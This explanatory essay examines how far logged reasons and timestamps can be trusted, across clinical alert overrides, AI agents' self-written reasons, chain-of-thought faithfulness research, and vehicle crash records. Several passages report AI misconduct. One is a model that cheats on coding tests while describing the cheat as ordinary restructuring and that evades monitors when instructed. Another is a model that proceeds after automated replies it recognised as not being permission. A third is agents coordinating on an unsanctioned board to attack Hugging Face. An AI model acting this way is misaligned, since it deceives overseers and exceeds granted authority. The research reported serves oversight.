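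The most popular reason fared worst. "Will monitor" is a promise, and a log entry written at the moment of the override can't show whether the doctor kept it. A broken promise doesn't prove that the doctor was insincere, and the criteria were strict about timing. For a patient on digoxin, for instance, a test had to follow within two weeks, so one ordered on day 15 would presumably have counted as a failure. Even so, an auditor who took "will monitor" as evidence of monitoring would have been wrong about two times out of three in this sample. (The sample consists of the heaviest overriders, so the figure for all doctors may be better.)

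The reviewers judged all 121 of those overrides appropriate. So in 78 cases the decision was appropriate but the recorded reason didn't come true. Whether an override was appropriate and whether its reason was accurate are separate questions, and a study may answer only one of them.

The fifth option, "Other", asked for a written explanation. Prescribers chose it 98 times and left the explanation blank 80 times. For 70 of those blanks, Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the patient's notes, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. "Patient has already tolerated combination" was one of the listed options, so many of these prescribers may have had a good reason but not bothered to find it on the list.

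Promises are common elsewhere too. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times, and in 661 of those cases (89%) they picked a planned action, such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient. To make such entries useful, the software would have to link each one to the later measurement or test, or record that none followed.

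People can also understand a listed reason differently from how its designers meant it. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined the use of the reason "Inaccurate warning" in the intensive care units of a large US hospital. Over five months, staff overrode 26,501 alerts and gave this reason for 268. Two reviewers checked the 93 overrides that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions, and found 61 (66%) appropriate.

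How often overrides were appropriate depended heavily on the type of alert. For allergies, 40 of 48 overrides were appropriate. In one, a patient's allergy entry for heparin also listed salt water as an ingredient, so the software flagged potassium chloride dissolved in salt water. For drug interactions, none of the 15 overrides were appropriate, because the warnings were accurate. The doctors may have meant that the risk was small under the close monitoring of intensive care, but they could not add a comment if they picked a listed reason. The zero is also partly due to the criteria, which counted an override as inappropriate if the combination could harm the patient, however rarely.

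*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, shows how much judgments about whether an override was appropriate depend on the criteria. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29% to 100% overall, and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions alone. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely with one another, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the spread. The studies covered different alerts and wards, and each team developed its own criteria. The review's figures need some care, because it lists the override rate found by Slight and colleagues as 53.4% when it was 60.2%. In their paper, 53.4% is the share of the sampled overrides that came from the ten most common interactions.

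An override can also be right because the alert was useless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that only 28 (7%) of 382 reviewed alerts were clinically relevant. The alerts were for 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode. Doctors who face alerts like these have little cause to choose their reasons for overriding them carefully.

### Comments that exposed faulty rules

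Some doctors who override an alert type what they think of it. A student at Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, noticed that some of the override reasons he was reading were angry. They had been stored in the database, but nobody had acted on them. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then tested in *Cranky comments* whether such comments could reveal faulty rules.

Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them received ten or more comments. One researcher read up to 50 comments per rule, 4,868 in all, and compared them with the patient's record and the rule's logic. A second researcher reviewed the findings. They called a rule broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its stated logic, and improvable if it did not account for something important in the patient's record.

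They found 62 broken rules, 13 improvable ones and 45 with no fault. The 75 faulty rules were 27% of all rules in use. The true share may well be higher, since nobody examined the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. But a single wrong alert was enough to make a rule "broken", so the figure doesn't show how many alerts were wrong.

One of the broken rules warned doctors if a patient on digoxin had low potassium, or no potassium result in the past 90 days. Doctors objected that there was a recent, normal result. The rule also fired when the potassium field held a word, such as "hemolyzed", which laboratories use for a damaged blood sample. After the hospital corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. A log of rule identifiers would not have exposed this fault, because each entry would have correctly named the rule that fired even when its message to the doctor was false.

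Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who were already taking one called carvedilol. The drug database classed carvedilol as an "alpha/beta blocker", a class the rule didn't include. Some comments on this rule identified the problem ("On carvedilol!!!!!!!"), while others were no help to an engineer ("you are stupid").

Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tried three ways of putting the likeliest faulty rules at the top of a list:

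| Ranking by | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 49% |
| Share of comments with "cranky" words or punctuation | 16 | 72% |
| Share of comments flagged by a trained text classifier | 17 | 74% |

Most of the 120 rules were faulty, so a random ranking would put 12 or 13 faulty ones in the top 20. The share of alerts that drew a comment was therefore useless for identifying faulty rules. A simple list of words expressing annoyance did almost as well as the classifier, which took far more work to set up. Comments averaged only 25 characters, so Partners decided that its staff could read all of them. The team that maintains the rules now gets a daily email with every comment from the past 24 hours and the cranky ones highlighted.

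The method works only where people record informative reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 38% of them, and for another 43% they picked "physician approved override", which only restates that an override took place. They typed a comment in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of those comments were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" and "Gjgfh".

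## Reasons written by language models

An AI agent can write the reason for its own action. Its reasons tend to be longer and more specific than the ones doctors leave when they override an alert, because fatigue doesn't limit how much a language model writes. The added details help an investigator only if they include what influenced the decision, and researchers have found many cases where they don't.

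### How the text gets into the log

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every new token depends on the text before it. An agent acts by writing a request in a fixed format, which another program carries out. For the 12,400-euro payment, the request would contain the supplier, the account number and the amount. The developer decides where the model writes its reason, and the position limits what the reason can have influenced:

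| Where the model writes the reason | What it can influence |
|---|---|
| In working notes before the request, called a chain of thought | The whole request |
| In a "reason" field at the start of the request | The supplier, account and amount that follow |
| In a "reason" field at the end of the request | Nothing in the request, which is already complete |
| In a summary after the payment | Nothing about the payment |

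The logging software stores the model's stated reason with a time but doesn't check it, so the entry shows only that the model wrote it. Even a reason written before the action may have had no effect on it.

A reason can also end up attached to a decision it didn't produce. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), a simulation of groups of AI agents, the software sampled each agent's action separately from the answer the agent had argued for, so the two could disagree. They disagreed in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions by honest agents whose reasons were visible. The software discarded the mismatched reasons. In 11.0% of all decisions it had the model write a new reason to fit the action, and in the other 16.2% it left the reason blank. The study's procedure caused these mismatches, so an ordinary agent wouldn't produce them at this rate. But unless a log marks replacement reasons, a reader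 can't tell them from the originals.

Rezaee and Boccagno (2026), in *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support*, describe a simple agent that keeps this kind of log. Every day Home Assistant, an open-source home automation program, starts the AI agent Claude Code, which follows a plain-text instruction file. The agent reviews 30 days of data on sleep, steps, phone use and bedtime routines, then adds, changes, keeps or removes reminders on the user's phone, up to three a day. The instructions also require it to record each decision and the reasoning behind it.

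The agent ran eight times between 14 and 20 August 2026, using Rezaee's own data. In the first three runs it changed nothing, recording that the patterns were unclear or the data too limited. On 16 August it added a reminder to take an afternoon walk, citing a repeated association between fewer steps and shorter sleep. In the last four runs it kept the reminder, recording that too little time had passed to judge its effect.

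Every run left a record, so a reader could distinguish a run that found nothing to change from one that had failed. A reader could also check the dates, the amount of data and the new reminder against Home Assistant. The reason for the reminder is harder to check. The 30-day periods that the agent reviewed on 15 and 16 August overlapped by 29 days, yet it found no clear pattern on the first day and a repeated one on the second. The extra day of data may have changed the result, or the model's output may have varied between runs despite nearly identical data. The recorded reason is compatible with both explanations. Rezaee and Boccagno were testing whether the parts of the system worked together, and they caution that their test doesn't establish that the agent's decisions were appropriate.

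Recent guidance on AI agents recommends that developers log more than this, including how the agent broke its goal into steps, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Rejected plans can matter to an auditor. For example, if the purchasing agent had considered splitting the 12,400 euros into two payments to stay under the limit, the company would want to know. But all of this information comes from the model's own account, which may be wrong about what influenced its decisions.

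### Testing reasons with hints

The standard experiment plants an influence that the researchers know about and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint towards another answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to C.
4. Read the model's written reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the hint.

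Only the hint differs between the two questions, so it is a cause of the change in the sense defined earlier. Reasoning that supports C with the facts of the question but leaves out the hint isn't faithful, even if it sounds sensible.

Some answers would have changed to C even without the hint. Suppose the answer changes to C on 200 of 1,000 questions when the researchers include the hint, and on 20 when they ask again without it. The hint then accounts for about 180 of the changes. If the model mentions the hint in 45 of those 180, it discloses the hint's influence about 25% of the time.

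Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran early experiments of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Biasing the questions towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that the models' reasoning did not mention the text that had influenced them.

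Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test on two of them. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. This may still be an improvement. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their counterparts without such training, but the comparison used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

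How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* also reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A purchasing agent could similarly acknowledge misleading notes on invoices but rely on a correct note from a supplier without mentioning it in its stated reason. An auditor who tested the agent only with misleading notes might wrongly conclude that it reports whatever influences it.

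### Looking past the text

Researchers can also compare the written reasoning with the model's internal state. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) describes tests that used probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as a second language model that read all of the reasoning, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. At least in these tests, the internal state held information about the hint that the second model couldn't get from the text.

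Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an agent to start from the premise that humans aren't changing the climate. The agent's final answer was almost the same as before, with a similarity score of 0.97. The paper concludes that the reasoning served as a justification after the fact. The answer clearly didn't depend on that premise, but the agent may have ignored it because it knew it was false. That would be good behavior, since few companies would want an agent that followed any false statement inserted into its notes.

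Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure how much each step of the reasoning depends on earlier ones. They link every step to the earlier steps that logically support it. From the model's probabilities they then calculate how much the earlier steps help to predict the later ones. The total, *D*, has two parts:

*D* = *D*₁ + *D*₂

*D*₂ is the information from the supporting steps, and *D*₁ is the extra information from all other earlier steps. The unfaithful share is *D*₁/*D*.

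Suppose the purchasing agent writes that the invoice is for 12,400 euros, that the supplier called the payment urgent in an email, and that the purchase order is also for 12,400 euros. It then concludes that it should pay because the invoice matches the order. Only the two amounts support this conclusion. If the amounts provide 6 bits of information about the conclusion and the remark about urgency adds 2 more, the unfaithful share for the conclusion is 2/8, or 25%.

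In tests on mathematics and on questions that require several facts, models with less faithful answers were consistently less certain of them. Correctness was only weakly or inconsistently related to faithfulness, so an auditor can't infer from a correct payment that the agent gave its real reason. The measure also takes the text of the problem as given, so it wouldn't count a hint in the invoice as hidden dependence, even though that kind of influence matters for logs.

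### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released on 3 September 2026, reports tests of a related property called monitorability, which is how well a reader can work out from the available record what a model did or what influenced it. The reader, called the monitor, was an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It received Astra's reasoning alone, Astra's actions and outputs alone, or all of these together.

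Some of the tests are hint experiments, in which OpenAI changes something in the task and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer. Others test whether the monitor can tell if Astra followed a certain method or cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

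When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less. Astra's reasoning often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and it was empty or nearly empty more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When Astra wrote at length, the gap mostly closed.

In a test with health questions, OpenAI changed the task in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. Its final answers were more open about the influence than its reasoning was, and they cited it more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's final answers did. A log that kept the reasoning but not the final answer would therefore omit the more faithful account.

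When Astra cheated on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, it often described the workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, more often wrote that it was bypassing a constraint, so an auditor who searched both logs for "bypass" would find more of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

OpenAI also tested whether the models could control the form and content of their reasoning on instruction, for example by avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. These are the success rates for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

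| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

One instruction to the models was not to think about the question, which was about the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. If the software had stored that text in a reason field, the log would have contained a fluent passage unrelated to the answer. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to do so.

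OpenAI ran these tests itself with its own model as the monitor, and the card attributes some of the differences between the two models to monitor errors or small numbers of cases. But the main result is unfavourable to OpenAI's own product, so the company had little reason to exaggerate it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

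### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

Many hint experiments use questions that a model can answer without writing anything first, and harder tasks may give different results. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than that allows, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and use them in later steps, much as a person multiplying two eight-digit numbers has to write down some of the working. Changing an intermediate result would then change the answer, so someone who reads the text is reading part of the computation that produced the answer.

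This is the main argument for keeping written reasoning, and people at the companies that build these models take it seriously. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

The Astra tests provide some support for it. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better overall than those that saw only actions, and their scores generally rose as the reasoning got longer. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text. The mug passage accompanied a question that Astra could apparently answer from memory.

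Written reasoning can also reveal a conflict that the rest of the log doesn't show. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra often asked the user for permission to take some actions. It sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of these cases its reasoning showed that it had recognized them as automated. Without the reasoning, the log would contain only a request, a reply and an action, and a reader could easily mistake the reply for approval.

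The argument has limits, though, because models are getting better at working without written steps. Astra can do many more tasks with its reasoning switched off than its predecessors could. Results from the UK institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a version with the reasoning switched off, but the results show that Astra depends less on its written text than earlier models did.

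Many decisions in an interrupt log are easy enough that a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. It can compare an invoice with a purchase order without written steps, so there are the weakest grounds for trusting the reasons it gives for routine payments. Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, it only has to include what the task requires. An agent could set out all the arithmetic for a complicated invoice and never mention that it trusted the supplier's new bank details because they were described as urgent in an email.

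Outsiders also may not have access to a model's chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought and had to use an older model for comparison. A company that buys access to a model may likewise have only a summary of its reasoning to log.

*Follow the Norm* (2026) defends model-written reasons by arguing that accountability rests on the explanation an actor gives to those who judge it, not on processes nobody can observe. On this view, even a reason written after the fact is useful for revealing the model's priorities. This seems right for some purposes. If a purchasing agent writes that it paid early because a supplier threatened to stop deliveries, the company can decide whether that is an acceptable reason to pay early and look for similar reasons across thousands of payments. But an engineer trying to prevent another mistaken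 payment needs the actual cause. If the agent misread the due date and made up the threat, a new rule on threats would not prevent the same mistake.

### Separate fields for claims, evidence and tests

Software can check the parts of a model-written reason that describe actions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that compares the tool calls (requests to other programs) an agent reports with the calls that separate software has intercepted. The comparison can reveal calls that the agent invented, concealed, or reported with the wrong tool or input. If an agent writes that it ruled out a network fault, the intercepted calls show whether it ran a network test, but not whether the result influenced its conclusion.

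Such checks are easier when the model puts each part of its reasoning in a separate field. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a detailed format of this kind. A record contains the claim and its type, the premises and evidence, objections, failed checks, any missing evidence, and a verdict. The system may not make a lasting change, such as approving a plan, until it has a record with a verdict. It adds corrections as linked revisions and never edits old records.

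Their example is a flood rescue in which a planning program wants to send a boat to four stranded residents:

| Claim | Verdict | Main grounds in the record |
|---|---|---|
| The North Channel is passable | Defer | The forecast gives a 0.92 chance of success, but conditions are unlike those the forecasting model knows |
| A drone can inspect the channel | Accept | Battery and weather are adequate, and the flight commits nobody to the route |
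| The North Channel is passable (revised) | Reject | The drone has seen debris |
| The southern detour is passable | Accept | There is a current report on the route |

The first row is a conflict event because a check stopped the planner's proposed action. The entry also lists the observation that could resolve the conflict, which few interrupt logs do. Chang and Chang chose the numbers to illustrate the format and didn't test the format in a real or simulated rescue.

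Separate fields can help an investigator find where an error arose. In the purchasing example, suppose the invoice was for 1,240 euros. If the evidence field contains 12,400, the agent misread the invoice. If the evidence field contains 1,240 but the claim is that the company owes 12,400, the mistake came later. Chang and Chang mention a companion system that traces failures to recorded stages in this way.

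A record can be complete even when the decision was wrong. The automatic checks "verify field consistency, not field truth", so a model that fabricates evidence can fill in every field and pass. If a purchasing agent writes that an invoice matches a purchase order that doesn't exist, the record may look correct until someone searches for the order.

Whether the format makes reasons more faithful depends partly on what the software does with the fields. *MARS* (2026) describes a system for analysing malware in which a language model lists its claims about a program, each with a category and a severity. A fixed formula outside the model then computes the score from those two fields. The claims therefore cause the score, and anyone with the stored claims and the formula can recompute it. But the claims and formula don't show why the model rated a claim as severe, and the model might rate it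 differently on another run. Similarly, when a failed check in TRACE holds the boat, the fields give the real reason for the hold, just as "DOSE-07" does for a blocked order.

In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (2026), models that committed to a conclusion and then defended it in a set structure answered 83.9% of questions correctly, compared with 78.6% when they reasoned freely first and 80.9% when they gave only an answer. This gain doesn't show that the stated reasons were faithful, because Liu and colleagues found accuracy to be a poor guide to faithfulness. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a model labelled the sentiment of texts and returned an explanation and several structured fields with each label. Using these as extra inputs did not reliably help identify wrong labels, though the paper notes that other fields might work better.

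*Breaking the Chain* (2026) addresses the question more directly, with a causal analysis of how faithful language models are to intermediate structures. Nobody has yet published a measurement for TRACE itself. Chang and Chang leave the evaluation to future work, in which they plan to remove decisive evidence from records and see whether the verdicts change. This would show whether a verdict depends on what is in the record. Researchers could test whether the record includes what influenced the model by running the hint experiment on the same questions in two versions, one where the model explains itself freely and one where it fills in the fields. If the model mentioned the hint more often when filling in the fields, for example in 60% of cases rather than 25%, the fields would have made its reasons more faithful.

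## Timestamps and the order of events

The timestamp in a log entry can be inaccurate because the clock may have been wrong, or the software may have read it some time after the event. It looks like the easiest part of the entry to trust because it is only a clock reading, whereas a rule's message can go out of date and a model's stated reason can omit what influenced it.

### What a timestamp fixes

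A timestamp's resolution is the smallest time difference it can record, and its accuracy is how close it is to the true time. A program can write a timestamp to the microsecond, such as 14:03:07.482913, using a clock that is 40 seconds slow. If the payment program writes only whole seconds, a hold at 14:03:07.1 and an approval at 14:03:07.9 get the same timestamp, so the timestamps don't show which came first.

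Clocks also drift. One that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds in a month, unless something corrects it. Most computers regularly fetch the time from a server, which keeps the drift small, but a correction can set the clock back. Suppose the payment program holds the 12,400-euro payment while its clock is five seconds fast. A correction then sets the clock right, and the employee approves the payment four seconds after the hold. The log records the hold at 14:03:07 and the approval at 14:03:06, which puts the two events in the wrong order.

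Some programs timestamp an entry when they store it, not when the event occurs. If such a program stores entries in batches every 30 seconds, a timestamp can be up to 30 seconds late. Reports that people file can lag much longer. Carmakers must report certain crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA noted numerous reports dated several months or more after the crashes. Counting these crashes by report date would put them in the wrong month. Recording the event time and the report time in separate fields avoids this mistake.

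### Comparing two clocks

These errors matter most when an investigator compares records from separate systems. Suppose the supplier's bank froze its account at about the moment the company paid, and the company and the bank disagree about which came first. They have separate clocks, each accurate to within 1.0 second. Here are two possible pairs of timestamps:

| Payment (company's clock) | Freeze (bank's clock) | Difference | True gap | Which came first |
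|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:11.0 | 14:03:12.5 | 1.5 s | −0.5 to 3.5 s | Unknown |
| 14:03:11.0 | 14:03:13.5 | 2.5 s | 0.5 to 4.5 s | Payment |

The order of two events is certain only if their timestamps differ by more than the sum of their errors, which here is 2 seconds. In the first row, the company may have paid as late as 14:03:12.0 and the bank may have frozen the account as early as 14:03:11.5, so the freeze may have come first. In the second row, the latest possible payment is half a second before the earliest possible freeze, so the payment came first.

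The same problem can arise when two cars collide, because UN Regulation 157 allows each car's recorder to be off by a second. The recorders log time in whole seconds, so two timestamps must differ by at least three seconds to show which event came first.

Intervals measured on a single clock are more reliable. The same clock timestamped the hold and the approval in the purchasing log, so the four seconds between them are correct even if the clock is a minute slow, provided nothing corrected it in between. If the two clocks in the table had each timestamped one of the events, the true interval could have been anywhere from two to six seconds.

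### Order without clocks

A program can also number its entries. These sequence numbers show the order in which the program wrote the entries, even if its clock jumps backwards, but not how much time passed between them. They also don't show the order of entries from different programs, such as whether the payment program's entry 57 came before the bank's entry 12.

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a way to order some events across programs without relying on clocks. He defined a relation called "happened before" with three rules:

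- If two events occur in the same program, the earlier one happened before the later one.
- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
- If *a* happened before *b*, and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

If the rules don't connect two events in either direction, Lamport called them concurrent, even if they were hours apart.

Programs can keep track of this relation with a counter. Each program adds one for every event and includes its current number in every message it sends. A program that receives a message with a higher number than its own first raises its counter to that number, then adds one. For the purchasing example, this might give:

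| Program | Event | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reads the invoice | 1 |
| Agent | Sends the payment request | 2 |
| Payment program | Receives the request | 3 |
| Payment program | Holds the payment | 4 |
| Supplier database | Changes the supplier's account number | 1 |

An event that happened before another always has a lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened first. The account change is numbered 1 and the hold is numbered 4, but no message connects them, so the account number may have changed before or after the hold. If the payment program had looked up the account number just before the hold, its query and the reply could have shown which came first.

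### Why order is not causation

Lamport's relation identifies events that could have influenced a later one, but doesn't show that they did. If the agent reads an email that calls a payment urgent and then proposes the payment, reading the email happened before the proposal, but the agent may have ignored it. A rerun without the email could test whether it influenced the proposal.

Events that influence a decision can also be missing from the logs. If the supplier phones the employee and asks for a quick approval, no program records the call. The log would show a hold followed by an approval, and a reader might conclude that the employee had simply checked the invoice.

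### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, built a timeline from the car's records. It shows how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go:

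| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
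| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The timeline and the software's design together explain why the predictions were wrong. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary. If an object stayed classed as a "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software predicted that it would move along the lane like other traffic, but the woman was walking across the lanes. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, which NTSB attributed to a design that didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

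The design also explains the delay in braking. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert during the pause. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, preventing the collision still required braking harder than the software's limit of 7 m/s². Uber had programmed the car to brake at that limit only if doing so would avoid a collision entirely, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

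The timeline shows the label at each moment but not why it changed. The system labeled the same woman with the same bicycle a vehicle at 4.2 seconds, switched between vehicle and unknown object over the next second or so, and labeled her a bicycle at 2.6 seconds. To explain these changes, an engineer would need to examine the sensor data and the software that interpreted it.

The car slowed from 44.6 to 43.2 mph for a right turn at the next intersection, under a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before impact. A reader of the speed column could wrongly conclude that the car was reacting to the woman, because it slowed just as the software began to place her in its path.

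The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, 0.18 seconds after the software planned its slowdown. The NTSB noted that a slight communication delay made it unclear whether the slowdown had begun before she took control.

The timing did help to rule out the impact itself as the trigger for a device that tightens the driver's seat belt. The device activated 1.7 seconds after impact, which was too late, and the NTSB attributed the activation to the car's second contact with the woman.

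Some important causes of the crash came well before the last few seconds. The operator had switched on Uber's software 19 minutes and 12 seconds earlier, which automatically switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. The timeline can't show what would have happened with Volvo's system on, but Volvo later estimated this by simulating 20 variations of the woman's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in a good result.

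The operator was also looking down from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Earlier in the drive, she had taken control three seconds after the software warned her of a disengagement, but the alert before the crash came 0.2 seconds before impact.

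An interrupt log of the final second before a crash might contain only an alert and the entry "Operator took control". Both would be accurate, but a reader who saw nothing else could think a person was driving when the crash became unavoidable.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the word "disengaged"

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found a similar pattern in crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, which can steer and control the car's speed under the driver's supervision. In 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles, the agency found that Autopilot stopped controlling the car on average less than one second before the first impact. Collision warnings had sounded just before impact in most of these crashes, and automatic emergency braking had intervened in about half. According to Fortune (2022), the 16 crashes injured 15 people and killed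 one.

Suppose a car's log has the entry "Autopilot disengaged" 0.8 seconds before a collision. Autopilot was off at the moment of impact, but a car at 60 mph travels only about 21 metres in 0.8 seconds, so Autopilot was in control for nearly the whole approach. The entry alone also doesn't show why Autopilot disengaged. The driver may have braked at the last moment, or the software may have reached a limit.

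NHTSA's reporting rules allow for this by covering a longer period before the crash. According to The Drive's 2022 article *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems*, carmakers had to report a crash if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This includes some cases where the driver deliberately took control 25 seconds before the crash, so a report under this rule doesn't show that the system contributed.

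The investigation ran from June 2022 to April 2024, according to NHTSA's *Closing Resume* (2024). Teslarati quotes the agency's summary of 956 crashes. NHTSA set aside 489 of them, for example because it had too little data or because the other vehicle was at fault. NHTSA counted 14 deaths in the remaining 467, which it divided into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle, and an attentive driver had time to respond | 211 |
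| The car left the road after the driver inadvertently disengaged Autosteer, the steering function | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

Drivers in the second group disengaged Autosteer by accident, and some may have thought the car was still steering itself. An entry such as "Driver disengaged Autosteer" would wrongly suggest that they had decided to take over. A log can use the same word for these disengagements, which probably helped to cause the crashes, and for one 0.8 seconds before impact, which is more likely to be a late response to a crash that was already about to happen.

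To judge whether drivers had time to respond, NHTSA estimated how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them (54%) and for less than two seconds in only 8. The agency could also tell from vehicle data how the driver had responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. The two figures cover different sets of crashes, but both suggest that many drivers had stopped paying attention well before the disengagement. The disengagement entry doesn't record how long the hazard had been visible.

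### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

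The main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. If it had succeeded, events in different transcripts would have been concurrent in Lamport's sense. The board connected the transcripts, because an agent must have posted a message before another could read it.

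The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators therefore searched for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They spaced the steps evenly between those moments. If an agent saw 10:00:00 and, 20 steps later, 10:10:00, they would place the fifth step at 10:02:30. That estimate would be several minutes off if the first step had taken eight minutes.

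The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours, in about 139,000 cases. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test favoured stretches where known times were close together, so errors elsewhere may be larger. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. For the ten where the agent had learned the time, the investigators' times were right to within a few seconds. Their times for the other ten were estimates, which were right to within a few minutes. This is accurate enough to follow an attack over several days, but often not to tell which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

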